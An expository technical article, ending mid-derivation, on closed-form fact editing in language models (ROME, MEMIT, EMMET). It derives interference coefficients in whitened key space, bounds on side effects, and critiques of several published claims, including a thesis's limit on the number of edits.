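# Overlapping keys and the limits of closed-form fact editing

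## Facts as keys and values in a model layer

Closed-form fact editing changes individual facts in a language model without retraining it. It uses a formula to compute new values for one or a few weight matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) later introduced MEMIT, which extends the approach to thousands of facts at once.

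Both methods treat the weight matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key and the value the matrix returns when given that key. If the keys of two facts point partly in the same direction, changing one fact's value also shifts the other's. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Knowledge in Superposition* that this side effect is the basic reason models deteriorate after many edits.

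### The two matrices of an MLP

A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, its hidden state, through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the model with 1.5 billion parameters on which most of the ROME experiments ran, has 48 of them. Each layer adds two things to the hidden state. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on every token separately. The MLP consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

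$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$$

Here x is the input for one token, after a rescaling step. The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands x into a longer vector, σ suppresses the negative entries, and the second matrix, $W_{proj}$, maps the result back to the size of the hidden state. In GPT-2 XL the hidden state has 1,600 entries and the vector in the middle has 6,400. That middle vector is the key, k. What the second matrix returns for it is the value. Since the editing formulas change only the second matrix, W without a subscript will stand for it from here on. (Attention modules have "keys" and "values" too, but these are unrelated.)

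Every token in the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French" produces a key in every layer, so an editor has to decide which one belongs to the fact. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues chose one using an experiment called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the subject tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the clean hidden state at one token and one layer at a time and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered. The state at the last subject token in a middle layer stood out, recovering 8.7 points on its own. Restoring only the MLP outputs at this token over ten consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention modules.

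This is why editors read the key at the last token of the subject, which is "Darrieux" in the example. The rule has exceptions, such as "Mitsubishi Electric", where the same experiment showed that the first word mattered and "Electric" hardly did.

The key at "Darrieux" still varies a little with the words before the name, so ROME averages it over a set of short random openings. The averaged key represents the subject rather than any particular statement about her. Facts about her mother tongue, birthplace and profession therefore share nearly the same key, and the value stored there has to encode all of them.

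ROME finds the new value in a separate step, using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes "English" the likely continuation when it replaces the MLP's normal output at "Darrieux". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were, so that changing her language does not also change how the model describes her. The search changes no weights, so "closed form" describes only the last step, in which a formula writes the finished key and value into W.

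### Storing pairs of vectors in a matrix

The memory itself is much older than language models. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described a linear associative memory in 1972: a matrix that stores vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ under keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and returns them by multiplication. Its simplest version is a sum in which each term is a value (a column) times a key (a row):

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W k_j = \sum_i (k_i^T k_j)\, v_i$$

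If the keys are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other), the inner product $k_i^T k_j$ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so every term but one drops out of the sum and the memory returns $v_j$ exactly. If the keys have length one but overlap, the memory returns $v_j$ plus the other values, each weighted by the inner product of its key with $k_j$.

Two keys in a plane show how overlap mixes values. Let $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one, and their inner product is 0.6. With $k_1$ as input, the memory returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. If $v_1$ leads to "French" and $v_2$ to "Russian", the layer outputs the vector for "French" plus 0.6 times the vector for "Russian".

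It is tempting to conclude that a matrix can store facts cleanly only under orthogonal keys, and descriptions of the method can leave that impression. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, for instance, mention unique retrieval for mutually orthogonal keys and bring in least squares for all others. Orthogonality is sufficient, but it is more than the memory needs. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. The least-squares memory is the W that makes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$ as small as possible, and its solution is $W = VK^+$, where $K^+$ is the pseudoinverse of K. When the keys are linearly independent (no key is a weighted sum of the others), $K^+K$ is the identity matrix, and so

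$$WK = VK^+K = V$$

Recall is exact, however much the keys overlap. In the example the least-squares memory is

$$W = v_1\,(1,\,-0.75) + v_2\,(0,\,1.25)$$

The first row vector has an inner product of 1 with $k_1$ and 0 with $k_2$, and the second has the reverse. Each row is now orthogonal to the other fact's key instead of being a key itself, which increases its length from 1 to 1.25. If the two keys had an inner product of 0.99, the length would be about 7, and a small deviation in the key, for example from an unusual context, would cause a large error in the output.

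The limit appears with a third key. In a plane, $k_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$ equals $0.35\,k_1 + 0.75\,k_2$, so any matrix that returns the right values for the first two keys must return $0.35\,v_1 + 0.75\,v_2$ for the third. Unless the third fact happens to have that value, no matrix can store all three exactly, and least squares spreads the error over them. The same holds whenever there are more keys than dimensions. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 dimensions. CounterFact, the test set that the ROME paper introduced, contains 20,391 different subjects, and the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web contains far more. A real layer therefore almost certainly has more keys than dimensions, so it already involves some compromise between facts before any edit.

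### What ROME and MEMIT solve for

An edit adds one more demand to such a memory. In ROME's case the new pair $(k_e, v_e)$ must fit exactly, and everything else should move as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_e = v_e$$

The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_e - Wk_e}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the desired value and the value W currently returns for $k_e$. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_e$ cancels the denominator and adds exactly this gap to the old output. The change to W is a column times a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name.

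C is the key covariance, the average of $kk^T$ over many keys (without subtracting the mean). It makes the formula usable without a list of the keys and values that a trained model stores, which nobody has. K appears in the solution only through the product $KK^T$, which Meng and colleagues estimate for ROME from 100,000 keys, up to a constant factor that cancels. They collected these keys at every token of a sample of Wikipedia articles, not only at names. The inverse of C tilts the row vector away from directions that are common among keys from ordinary text. If C were replaced with the identity matrix, the row would be $k_e$, and the edit would not account for where the other keys lie.

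Later descriptions sometimes omit this part. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, print the ROME update without C and the MEMIT update without its term for stored keys, and they say that neither method has an explicit mechanism to preserve other facts. The original formulas do have one, though that doesn't show how well it works.

MEMIT replaces the exact constraint with a second sum of squared errors. With the keys and values of the new facts as the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$, it looks for

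$$\text{the } \hat W \text{ that minimises}\quad \|\hat W K - V\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

and the solution is

$$\hat W = W + R\,K_1^T\,(\lambda C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

R collects the gaps for all new facts. The number λ sets the weight of the stored keys relative to the new ones, and Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value in the MEMIT paper. Since C is an average over keys, this value treats the old contents of the layer as 15,000 typical keys, each weighted the same as one new key. The edited layer fits the new facts only approximately. MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

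Both derivations assume that W is already the least-squares solution for the old pairs, although training optimised next-token prediction instead. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still lists this as an assumption in its account of MEMIT. The mismatch matters less if V is defined as the layer's current outputs, V = WK. W then fits the old pairs exactly, and the same formulas give the change that disturbs those outputs least. They do not guarantee that the current outputs of this one layer are the right thing to protect.

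### How to tell whether an edit worked

An edit should work on the prompt used to make it (efficacy), carry over to other wordings (generality) and leave unrelated facts unchanged (locality). The original papers use "generalization" and "specificity" for the last two. CounterFact has 21,919 records for testing all three, each with a false fact to insert. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) reprints the record that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The table shows how the tests apply to this record. It also gives the ROME paper's average scores, in per cent, for GPT-2 XL before and after an edit, over 7,500 records.

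| Measure | A prompt from the record | The edit passes if | Before | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | "English" is more probable than "French" | 22.2 | 100.0 |
| Generality | an unrelated sentence, then "Danielle Darrieux, a native" | "English" is more probable than "French" | 24.7 | 96.4 |
| Locality | "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" | "French" is more probable than "English" | 78.1 | 75.4 |

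The locality score has to be compared with the unedited model's score in the column before it. The unedited model already fails on more than a fifth of these prompts, so a ROME edit accounts for only 2.7 of the 24.6 points by which the score falls short of 100. The test is hard because the neighbouring subjects all share the old answer, and Meng and colleagues chose them because their representations should lie close to that of the edited subject, where spillover is most likely. But it is also lenient, because it compares only two words. An edit that made the model more likely to answer "German" for Léon Blum would pass as long as "French" stayed more likely than "English".

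A single ROME edit, then, does little measurable harm. But in the MEMIT paper's tests on GPT-J, ROME did well for up to 10 edits in a row and began to degrade at 32.

### Superposition and the claim about overlap

Hu and colleagues explain the decline by superposition, a concept from Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work on toy models. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Three neurons can represent three features in directions that are all at right angles, but a network that represents six features with three neurons has to let some of the directions overlap. Overlap alone does not prove superposition, because two keys may have a non-zero inner product simply because their subjects have something in common, even in a space with many unused dimensions.

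Hu and colleagues argue that an edit leaves another fact's value unchanged only if the two facts' keys are orthogonal in whitened space, rather than in the raw key space. Whitening multiplies the keys by $C^{-1/2}$ to even out differences in how much text uses each direction. They found overlap in whitened space in every layer of all eleven models they examined. They conclude that interference is unavoidable and accumulates with each edit until the model loses both its original facts and the edited ones, and they call superposition "the fundamental reason for the failure of lifelong editing".

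## How one edit changes the output for other keys

Whether an edit to Danielle Darrieux also affects Léon Blum depends largely on one coefficient, which Hu and colleagues derive from the ROME formula in a few lines. Let $k_e$ be the edited key, $k_j$ any other key, and $\delta = v_e - Wk_e$ the gap between the new value and the old one. Multiplying the edited matrix by $k_j$ gives

$$\hat W k_j = W k_j + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T k_j$$

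The first term on the right is the old output. Moving it to the left and writing out Λ leaves

$$\hat W k_j - W k_j = p(e,j)\,\delta, \qquad p(e,j) = \frac{k_e^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

The ratio p(e,j), called the interference coefficient, is the fraction of the change in the edited key's value that also applies to the value of $k_j$. It equals 1 for the edited key itself. If it is 0.1 for Léon Blum, the layer's output at "Blum" moves by a tenth of δ, and if it is negative, the output moves in the opposite direction from δ.

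This equation is exact. It does not need the assumption that training left W at the least-squares solution, because the old output cancels whatever W was. Nor does the edit change $k_j$, which the model computes before it reaches the edited matrix. (Keys in later layers do change, since they depend on this layer's output.)

The edit adds the same vector δ to the output for every other key, scaled by a factor that depends on the key but not on the values the matrix stores. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) first used this kind of edit in image generators, for example to put hats on horses' heads. They pointed out in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* that the direction of the update depends only on the edited key and the overall statistics of keys. Changing Darrieux's mother tongue to English or to Swahili therefore produces a different δ but affects the same other keys in the same proportions.

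Whether a coefficient of 0.1 changes the answer for Léon Blum depends on how long δ is, how close the competing answers were before the edit, and how later layers process the shift. Editors sometimes want a large coefficient. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to measure how much of an English edit reaches the key for the same subject in German or Hindi.

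### The coefficient in ROME's released code

The first public version of ROME did not quite have this coefficient. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code mixes two keys for the edited subject: the average over random openings, $k_e$, and the key from the plain prompt without an opening, which we can call $k_o$. It uses $k_e$ for the row vector but $k_o$ for the gap and in one place in the denominator. The fraction of the gap that reaches another key then becomes

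$$\frac{k_e^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_o} = \frac{p(e,j)}{p(e,o)}$$

Gupta and colleagues give the code's update, and rewriting it as a ratio of two coefficients is a further step. If the two keys nearly agree, p(e,o) is close to 1 and the mistake hardly matters. If p(e,o) is 0.02, the mistake multiplies all side effects by fifty.

Gupta and colleagues were looking for the cause of "disabling edits", single edits after which a model might repeat one word endlessly. These edits made unusually large changes to the weights. Using $k_e$ throughout made the changes orders of magnitude smaller. It also raised locality from 75.8 to 80.6 per cent across 5,000 separate edits of GPT-J.

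*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports a problem that remains after this correction. Edits that used to break the model now fail on the plain prompt, because the plain key differs greatly from the averaged one. Adding one of the random openings before the test prompt raised efficacy on these cases to 100 per cent in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A small p(e,o) would explain both the earlier collapse and the later failure. The collapse is therefore a fault of the implementation, and the derived coefficient describes only the corrected version.

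### Whitened space

The numerator of p would be an ordinary inner product if $C^{-1}$ did not stand in the middle. Because C is symmetric, its inverse splits into two equal factors, $C^{-1} = C^{-1/2}C^{-1/2}$, and each key can take one of them:

$$p(i,j) = \frac{\tilde k_i^T \tilde k_j}{\tilde k_i^T \tilde k_i}, \qquad \tilde k = C^{-1/2}k$$

The vectors $\tilde k$ are the keys in whitened space. The average of $\tilde k\tilde k^T$ over the corpus is $C^{-1/2}\,C\,C^{-1/2}$, the identity matrix, so corpus keys now have the same mean square in every direction. Suppose keys had a mean square of 100 along one direction, in which almost every token's key has a large component, and of 1 along another. Whitening divides the first component of each key by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Two keys that were similar only because both had a large component in the first direction may be much less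 similar after whitening.

*Low-Rank Updates of Matrix Square Roots* (2022) defines a whitening matrix as any matrix Z for which $Z^TZ$ equals the inverse covariance. The matrix $C^{-1/2}$ is one of several choices, and the choice does not affect p, which depends on Z only through $Z^TZ$. However, C must be invertible, which for GPT-2 XL requires at least 6,400 linearly independent keys. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, regard this condition as always met in practice, because editors estimate C from far more keys than that.

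Whitening was part of this line of work before Hu and colleagues connected it with superposition. Yang and colleagues trace it to the 2020 paper on image generators and describe the corpus keys as draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with a density proportional to

$$e^{-k^T C^{-1} k/2}$$

The quantity in the exponent, $h = k^TC^{-1}k$, is the key's leverage. It equals the key's squared length in whitened space and is also the denominator of p. Under the Gaussian description, a key with high leverage is improbable, either because it points in a direction that is rare in the corpus or because it is unusually long.

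Geometrically, p(i,j) measures how far $\tilde k_j$ extends along $\tilde k_i$, in units of the length of $\tilde k_i$. This is why p(i,j) and p(j,i) differ. They share a numerator, but the first divides it by the leverage of key i and the second by the leverage of key j:

$$\frac{p(i,j)}{p(j,i)} = \frac{h_j}{h_i}, \qquad p(i,j)\,p(j,i) = \cos^2\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two keys in whitened space. Both identities follow directly from the definition, and they make it possible to get more out of Hu and colleagues' published values. In the first layer of GPT2-Small, they report a coefficient of 0.98 from the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky to the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and 0.87 in the other direction. The cosine between the two keys in whitened space must then be about 0.92, and the leverage of Bukovsky's key about 13 per cent higher. In GPT2-Large, the coefficient from "Microsoft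 Internet Explorer 6" to "Internet Explorer 5" is 0.68, but only 0.50 the other way.

Hu and colleagues read a coefficient close to 1 as a sign that two keys are very similar, which is right if their leverages are about equal. But the coefficient can exceed 1. If another key has the same whitened direction as the edited key and is twice as long, its output changes by 2δ, so an edit can change an unrelated value more than the value it was meant to change.

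### Three keys in a plane

A small example shows how far whitened and raw overlap can come apart. The keys are made up and the numbers are fresh working from the formula above, not results from a paper. Take the two keys used earlier to show how overlap mixes values, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose cosine is 0.6. If they are the only stored keys, then

$$C = KK^T = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

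The inner product of $C^{-1}k_1$ with $k_2$ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so editing $k_1$ does not change the value of $k_2$, even though the cosine between the two keys is large. The vector (1, −0.75) is also the row that the least-squares memory used earlier to recall both values without error.

The same thing happens whenever there are as many stored keys as dimensions, the keys are linearly independent, and C is computed from exactly these keys. Then $K^T(KK^T)^{-1}K$ is the identity matrix, so the keys are orthogonal in whitened space however close together they are in raw space.

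Now add a third key, this time $k_3 = (0, 1)$. It is orthogonal to $k_1$ in raw space. The matrices become

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 1.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.82 & -0.24\\ -0.24 & 0.68\end{pmatrix}$$

and the coefficients are:

| Edited key | Its leverage | Effect on $k_1$ | Effect on $k_2$ | Effect on $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.82 | 1 | 0.366 | −0.293 |
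| $k_2$ | 0.50 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.800 |
| $k_3$ | 0.68 | −0.353 | 0.588 | 1 |

Editing $k_1$ now moves the value of $k_2$ by more than a third of δ. It also moves the value of $k_3$, which has no raw overlap with $k_1$, by almost three tenths of δ in the opposite direction.

This happens because the update has to compromise between the two other keys. Up to the common factor δ, the update is a row vector whose inner product with $k_1$ must be 1, so it has the form (1, t) with t free. It shifts the value of $k_2$ by 0.6 + 0.8t and the value of $k_3$ by t. If $k_2$ were the only other key, t = −0.75 would remove the interference completely, but that choice also shifts the value of $k_3$ by −0.75. The closed form minimises the sum of the two squared shifts, $(0.6 + 0.8t)^2 + t^2$, which gives t = −0.293 and shifts the value of $k_3$ somewhat to reduce the shift for $k_2$.

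The table also shows the asymmetry. Editing $k_2$ changes the output for $k_1$ by 0.600, while editing $k_1$ changes the output for $k_2$ by only 0.366. The key $k_2$ lies between the other two, in the direction most common among the stored keys, and has the lowest leverage.

In real models, C does not come from the keys whose interference is being measured. Hu and colleagues, for instance, computed p for 128 facts with a C from Wikipedia. If C were built from those 128 keys alone, with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse, the coefficient would be zero for every pair as long as the keys were linearly independent, which they can be in a space of several thousand dimensions. The non-zero values therefore depend on where the keys lie relative to everything else in the corpus, as well as to each other.

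### When the raw cosine can mislead

The raw cosine between two keys does not reliably predict interference when an edit uses C. In the example, it would have predicted interference of 0.6 where there was none, and no interference where there was −0.293. It gives the right answer for edits to $k_2$ because C stretches that key without turning it, but this isn't guaranteed for other keys.

*AnyEdit++* (2026) derives an interference term of the form $k_t^TAk_j$, where A is a matrix from the update. For keys of equal length, minimising this term is equivalent to minimising their cosine similarity if A is a multiple of the identity matrix. The paper treats the two as equivalent whenever A is well-conditioned, meaning that it does not stretch some directions far more than others, but good conditioning is not enough. In the example with three keys, C has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, so it stretches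 one direction only twice as much as the other, yet two keys with a cosine of 0 have a whitened cosine of −0.32. By Wielandt's inequality, the largest possible whitened cosine of two orthogonal keys is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. This is one third for κ = 2 and 0.98 for κ = 100.

The raw inner product does matter if the editor leaves out C. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, propose leaving it out for edits that change several facts about one subject. They argue that $C^{-1}$ magnifies small differences between a statement and a question about the same fact, so the edit fails when the wording changes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the resulting deviation in the layer's output from about 26.1 to 17.4. They say this would not harm locality because keys of different subjects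 are already nearly orthogonal in raw space, with an average cosine of 0.04 in one comparison.

Their measurement supports the first point better than the second. Some pairs can overlap a lot even when the average is close to zero, and the measurement compares only subjects, while C also protects the keys of ordinary words. It is also hard to attribute the fall in the deviation to the change of direction alone, because the identity matrix and C are on different scales, so swapping them also changes how strongly the formula penalises any change to the weights.

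### Replacing the exact constraint with a penalty

In MEMIT this strength is an explicit setting, λ. For a single new key the least-squares update is

$$\hat W = W + \delta\,k_e^T(\lambda C + k_ek_e^T)^{-1}$$

The matrix in brackets is λC plus a matrix of rank one, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of such a sum. What follows applies that formula to the published update, with C as the average of $kk^T$. Multiplying by another key $k_j$ then yields

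$$\hat W k_j - W k_j = \frac{k_e^TC^{-1}k_j}{\lambda + k_e^TC^{-1}k_e}\,\delta = \frac{h_e}{\lambda + h_e}\;p(e,j)\,\delta$$

where $h_e$ is the leverage of the edited key. For the edited key itself p is 1, so its value moves by $h_e/(\lambda + h_e)$ times δ instead of by all of δ. This is the same factor that reduces the change at every other key. A stronger penalty makes the edit and its side effects smaller in equal proportion, and as λ approaches zero, the result approaches ROME's.

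Suppose $h_e$ = 15,000 and p(e,j) = 0.2. With λ = 15,000, the edited value moves by half of δ and the value for key j moves by a tenth of δ. Raising λ to 45,000 reduces these movements to a quarter and a twentieth of δ, but their ratio stays at 0.2.

*O-Edit* (2024) describes a larger λ as a way to retain more existing knowledge while still allowing new updates, and ROME's exact constraint as potentially more disruptive. For a single key, a larger λ does reduce the absolute size of the disturbance, but it cannot make the edit more selective. Using ROME with a smaller target change would have exactly the same effect. A smaller change can still be useful when, for example, half of δ is enough to make "English" more probable than "French", because the other half adds side effects without helping the edit pass its test.

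How much λ weakens an edit depends on the leverage of the edited key, $k^TC^{-1}k$. Averaged over the corpus, leverage equals the trace of $C^{-1}C$, which is the number of dimensions of a key, or 16,384 for GPT-J. With the typical λ of 15,000, a key of average leverage would receive 52 per cent of the requested change in a one-layer edit. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for LLaMA, but one cannot tell from these values alone which model gets the gentler edits.

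Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli compared the least-squares formula with a corrected version of ROME by editing 1,000 CounterFact facts, one at a time and in a single layer. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two methods' efficacy, generality and locality scores differed by at most 0.2 points. This may be because subject names have much higher leverage than average tokens, or because part of δ is enough to pass the tests. On Llama-2-7B, the least-squares edit scored lower on generality (91.7 against 96.7 per cent) and higher on locality (82.8 against 80.8 per cent), as expected from a weaker edit.

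MEMIT as Meng and colleagues designed it also makes up for part of the shortfall, because it edits several layers in turn and remeasures the remaining gap before each one. If each of GPT-J's six edited layers achieved 52 per cent of its requested change, and later layers passed the changes on unaltered, about 79 per cent of the total would arrive. The larger requests also increase the side effects in each layer. When a batch contains several new keys, the matrix inverse mixes their edits, and a single factor no longer describes the result.

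## The least interference a closed-form edit can cause

Tuning MEMIT's λ cannot make an edit to a single key more selective. The ROME formula implies an exact limit on how selective any edit to one matrix can be.

### The minimum for one edit

Let C be the sum $KK^T$ over the stored keys, as in the earlier example with three keys in a plane. A weight change Δ moves the outputs for the stored keys by ΔK, and the total squared movement is

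$$\|\Delta K\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^T)$$

ROME's change is $\Delta = \delta\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T/h_e$, where $h_e = k_e^TC^{-1}k_e$ is the leverage of the edited key. Inserting it gives

$$\|\Delta K\|^2 = |\delta|^2\,\frac{k_e^T C^{-1} C\, C^{-1} k_e}{h_e^2} = \frac{|\delta|^2}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

No other change to the matrix can reach the target with less total squared movement, $\|\Delta C^{1/2}\|^2$. Any Δ that reaches the target satisfies $\Delta k_e = \delta$, or equivalently $(\Delta C^{1/2})(C^{-1/2}k_e) = \delta$. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so $|\delta|^2$ is at most $\|\Delta C^{1/2}\|^2 h_e$. The total squared movement is therefore at least $|\delta|^2/h_e$. ROME reaches this minimum with a rank-one matrix, so a higher rank would not reduce the movement. A least-squares edit for one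 key makes a smaller change than $\delta$, with the least movement possible for that change.

If the edited key is itself one of the stored keys, the total includes the intended change. Subtracting it leaves the damage to the others:

$$|\delta|^2\left(\frac{1}{h_e} - 1\right)$$

When C is a sum, the leverage of a stored key lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1, and the damage is zero, exactly when the key lies outside the span of the other keys, meaning no weighted sum of them produces it. In the example with three keys, the first has a leverage of 0.82, so the damage is 1/0.82 − 1 = 0.2195 times $|\delta|^2$. The squares of its two coefficients, 0.366 and −0.293, add up to the same number.

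This minimum is for the total interference, which counts each key as often as it occurs. If $k_2$ occurred 100 times in the example, the best edit to $k_1$ would move the value of $k_2$ by only 0.009δ but the value of $k_3$ by −0.74δ. In a sample of Wikipedia, the keys of common words occur far more often than the key of Léon Blum, so the formula protects them more. An editor who cares about particular facts could give their keys more weight, but the values of the other keys would then change more overall.

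The minimum also does not apply if the editor shortens δ or spreads the edit over several layers. The total is proportional to the square of δ's length, so a shorter δ reduces it. Spreading the edit evenly over six layers reduces the total in each layer to a thirty-sixth, but the shifts add up in later layers. If another key has similar coefficients in all six layers, the combined shift is about as large as the shift from a single-layer edit.

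### How small a typical coefficient can be

From here on, C is again the average over corpus keys, so leverage has a mean of m, the number of dimensions of a key. The calculation above now gives the mean squared interference coefficient over all corpus keys:

$$\text{mean of } p(e,j)^2 = \frac{1}{h_e}$$

For an edited key of average leverage, the root-mean-square coefficient is therefore $1/\sqrt m$. This is 0.018 for GPT-2 Small, whose keys have 3,072 dimensions, 0.0125 for GPT-2 XL and 0.008 for GPT-J. Hu and colleagues do not derive this average, which holds however the keys are distributed.

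A few coefficients can be large even when the average is small. The share of corpus keys with a coefficient of size $t$ or more is at most $1/(h_e t^2)$. If the edited key has average leverage in GPT-J, up to 0.6 per cent of corpus keys could have a coefficient of 0.1 or more, and one in 16,384 could have a coefficient of 1. If the edited key has four times the average leverage, both limits fall to a quarter of those values.

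Lloyd Welch found a closely related limit in 1974, while studying signals that should interfere with each other as little as possible. Among n vectors of length one in m dimensions, with n larger than m, at least one pair has an inner product whose size is no smaller than

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m\,(n-1)}}$$

The proof uses the matrix of all inner products. Its diagonal sums to n and it has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, so its squared entries sum to at least $n^2/m$. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, n(n − 1), gives the square of the bound. The bound is therefore a lower bound on the root mean square of the off-diagonal inner products as well as on their largest magnitude.

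Interference coefficients have the same lower bound, regardless of the keys' lengths. When C is the sum over n stored keys, their leverages add up to m, so the average of 1/h − 1 is at least n/m − 1. Dividing by the n − 1 other keys gives the square of Welch's expression. For the 20,391 subjects in CounterFact and the 6,400 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, the bound is 0.0104, and with many more keys it approaches $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.0125.

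These numbers are far below the largest overlaps in Hu and colleagues' data. If 128 keys pointed in random directions in the whitened space of GPT-2 Small, the largest coefficient among them would be about 0.07, but the coefficient from Mayakovsky to Bukovsky in that model is 0.98. A shortage of dimensions forces some interference, but typically only in the hundredths, so something about these two keys must make them similar.

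### A claimed limit on the number of edits

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, derives a limit on editing from similar considerations, under the name "Locality-Generalisation Impossibility". The theorem concerns n features stored under keys in d dimensions, with a ratio α = n/d above 1. According to the theorem, any edit that reaches its target moves the output for a randomly chosen other key by an average of at least

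$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\,|\delta|\left(1 - \frac1\alpha\right)$$

where c is a constant describing how much the keys overlap. "Generalisation" has an unusual meaning here: it requires only that the edited key return its new value, which is closer to efficacy than to success on paraphrases. From the theorem Guo derives a budget of edits,

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

where η is the average length of a change and τ is the largest acceptable movement. For Llama-2 7B this comes to about 13 edits, after which the thesis advises retraining.

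The argument correctly shows that with more keys than dimensions, the leverages cannot all be 1, so some edits must have side effects. But the theorem asserts a minimum amount of interference for every edit, and its stated assumption is too weak to support that. The theorem assumes that the inner product of two keys is *at most* c/√d, but the proof treats the inner products as random draws from a Gaussian distribution and then uses c/√d as a lower limit.

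The theorem fails without randomness. Suppose that, in 4,097 dimensions, one key is orthogonal to all the others. The remaining 4,096 dimensions contain two sets of 4,096 orthogonal keys, and every key in one set has an inner product of plus or minus 1/64 with every key in the other. (Such sets can be built from Hadamard matrices, which contain only 1 and −1 and have orthogonal rows.) All 8,193 keys satisfy the assumption with Guo's c of 1.10, and α is about 2, but an edit to the first key changes no other output. For random keys, the theorem gives the right order of magnitude. With Guo's values it gives 0.009 times |δ|, while the leverage identity gives a root mean square of 0.011.

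The formula for the edit budget, K*, is also inconsistent with Guo's assumptions about how edits combine. Guo treats the edits as independent and states that the variance of their combined interference grows in proportion to their number. The typical movement would then grow with the square root of the number of edits and reach the thesis's tolerance of 0.1 after about 85. In the formula, the movement grows in direct proportion to the number of edits, as if all the shifts pointed the same way.

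The figure of 13 also depends on setting d to 4,096, the size of the hidden state in Llama-2 7B. ROME's keys in this model have 11,008 dimensions. Guo's α of 2.1 corresponds to about 8,600 features. If the key space had the same number of features, the theorem would set no limit, because there would be fewer features than dimensions.

Guo reports that the predictions closely match experiments, with 4.7 edits predicted and 5 observed for GPT-2 Small, and 12.8 predicted and 13 observed for Llama-2 7B. However, Guo calibrates τ on the point at which retention of TriviaQA facts visibly suffers, and the prediction for Llama-2 7B ranges from 6 to 19 for values of τ between 0.05 and 0.15. Measured retention under ROME falls steadily, with no break near 13 edits, from 99.1 per cent after one edit to 90.8 after 10, 84.1 after 15 and 58.1 after 50. For MEMIT the formula predicts about 38 edits. Guo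 writes that retention stays above 90 per cent until about 25, but the table in the thesis puts it at 83.7 per cent by then.

Such a limit may exist for particular models and editors, but the theorem does not establish it. A decline after a dozen edits is no evidence that the formula correctly identifies the cause.

### Several new facts at once

A batch edit avoids the question of how successive shifts add up, because it solves for all new facts together. Gupta and colleagues, who compared the ROME and MEMIT objectives, also extended ROME's exact constraint to batches in a method they call EMMET. With the new keys as the columns of $K_e$ and their gaps as the columns of R, its weight change is

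$$\Delta = R\,G^{-1}K_e^TC^{-1}, \qquad G = K_e^TC^{-1}K_e$$

G contains the inner products of the new keys in whitened space. With C as the sum over stored keys, the same steps as for one key give a total squared movement of

$$\|\Delta K\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(R\,G^{-1}R^T)$$

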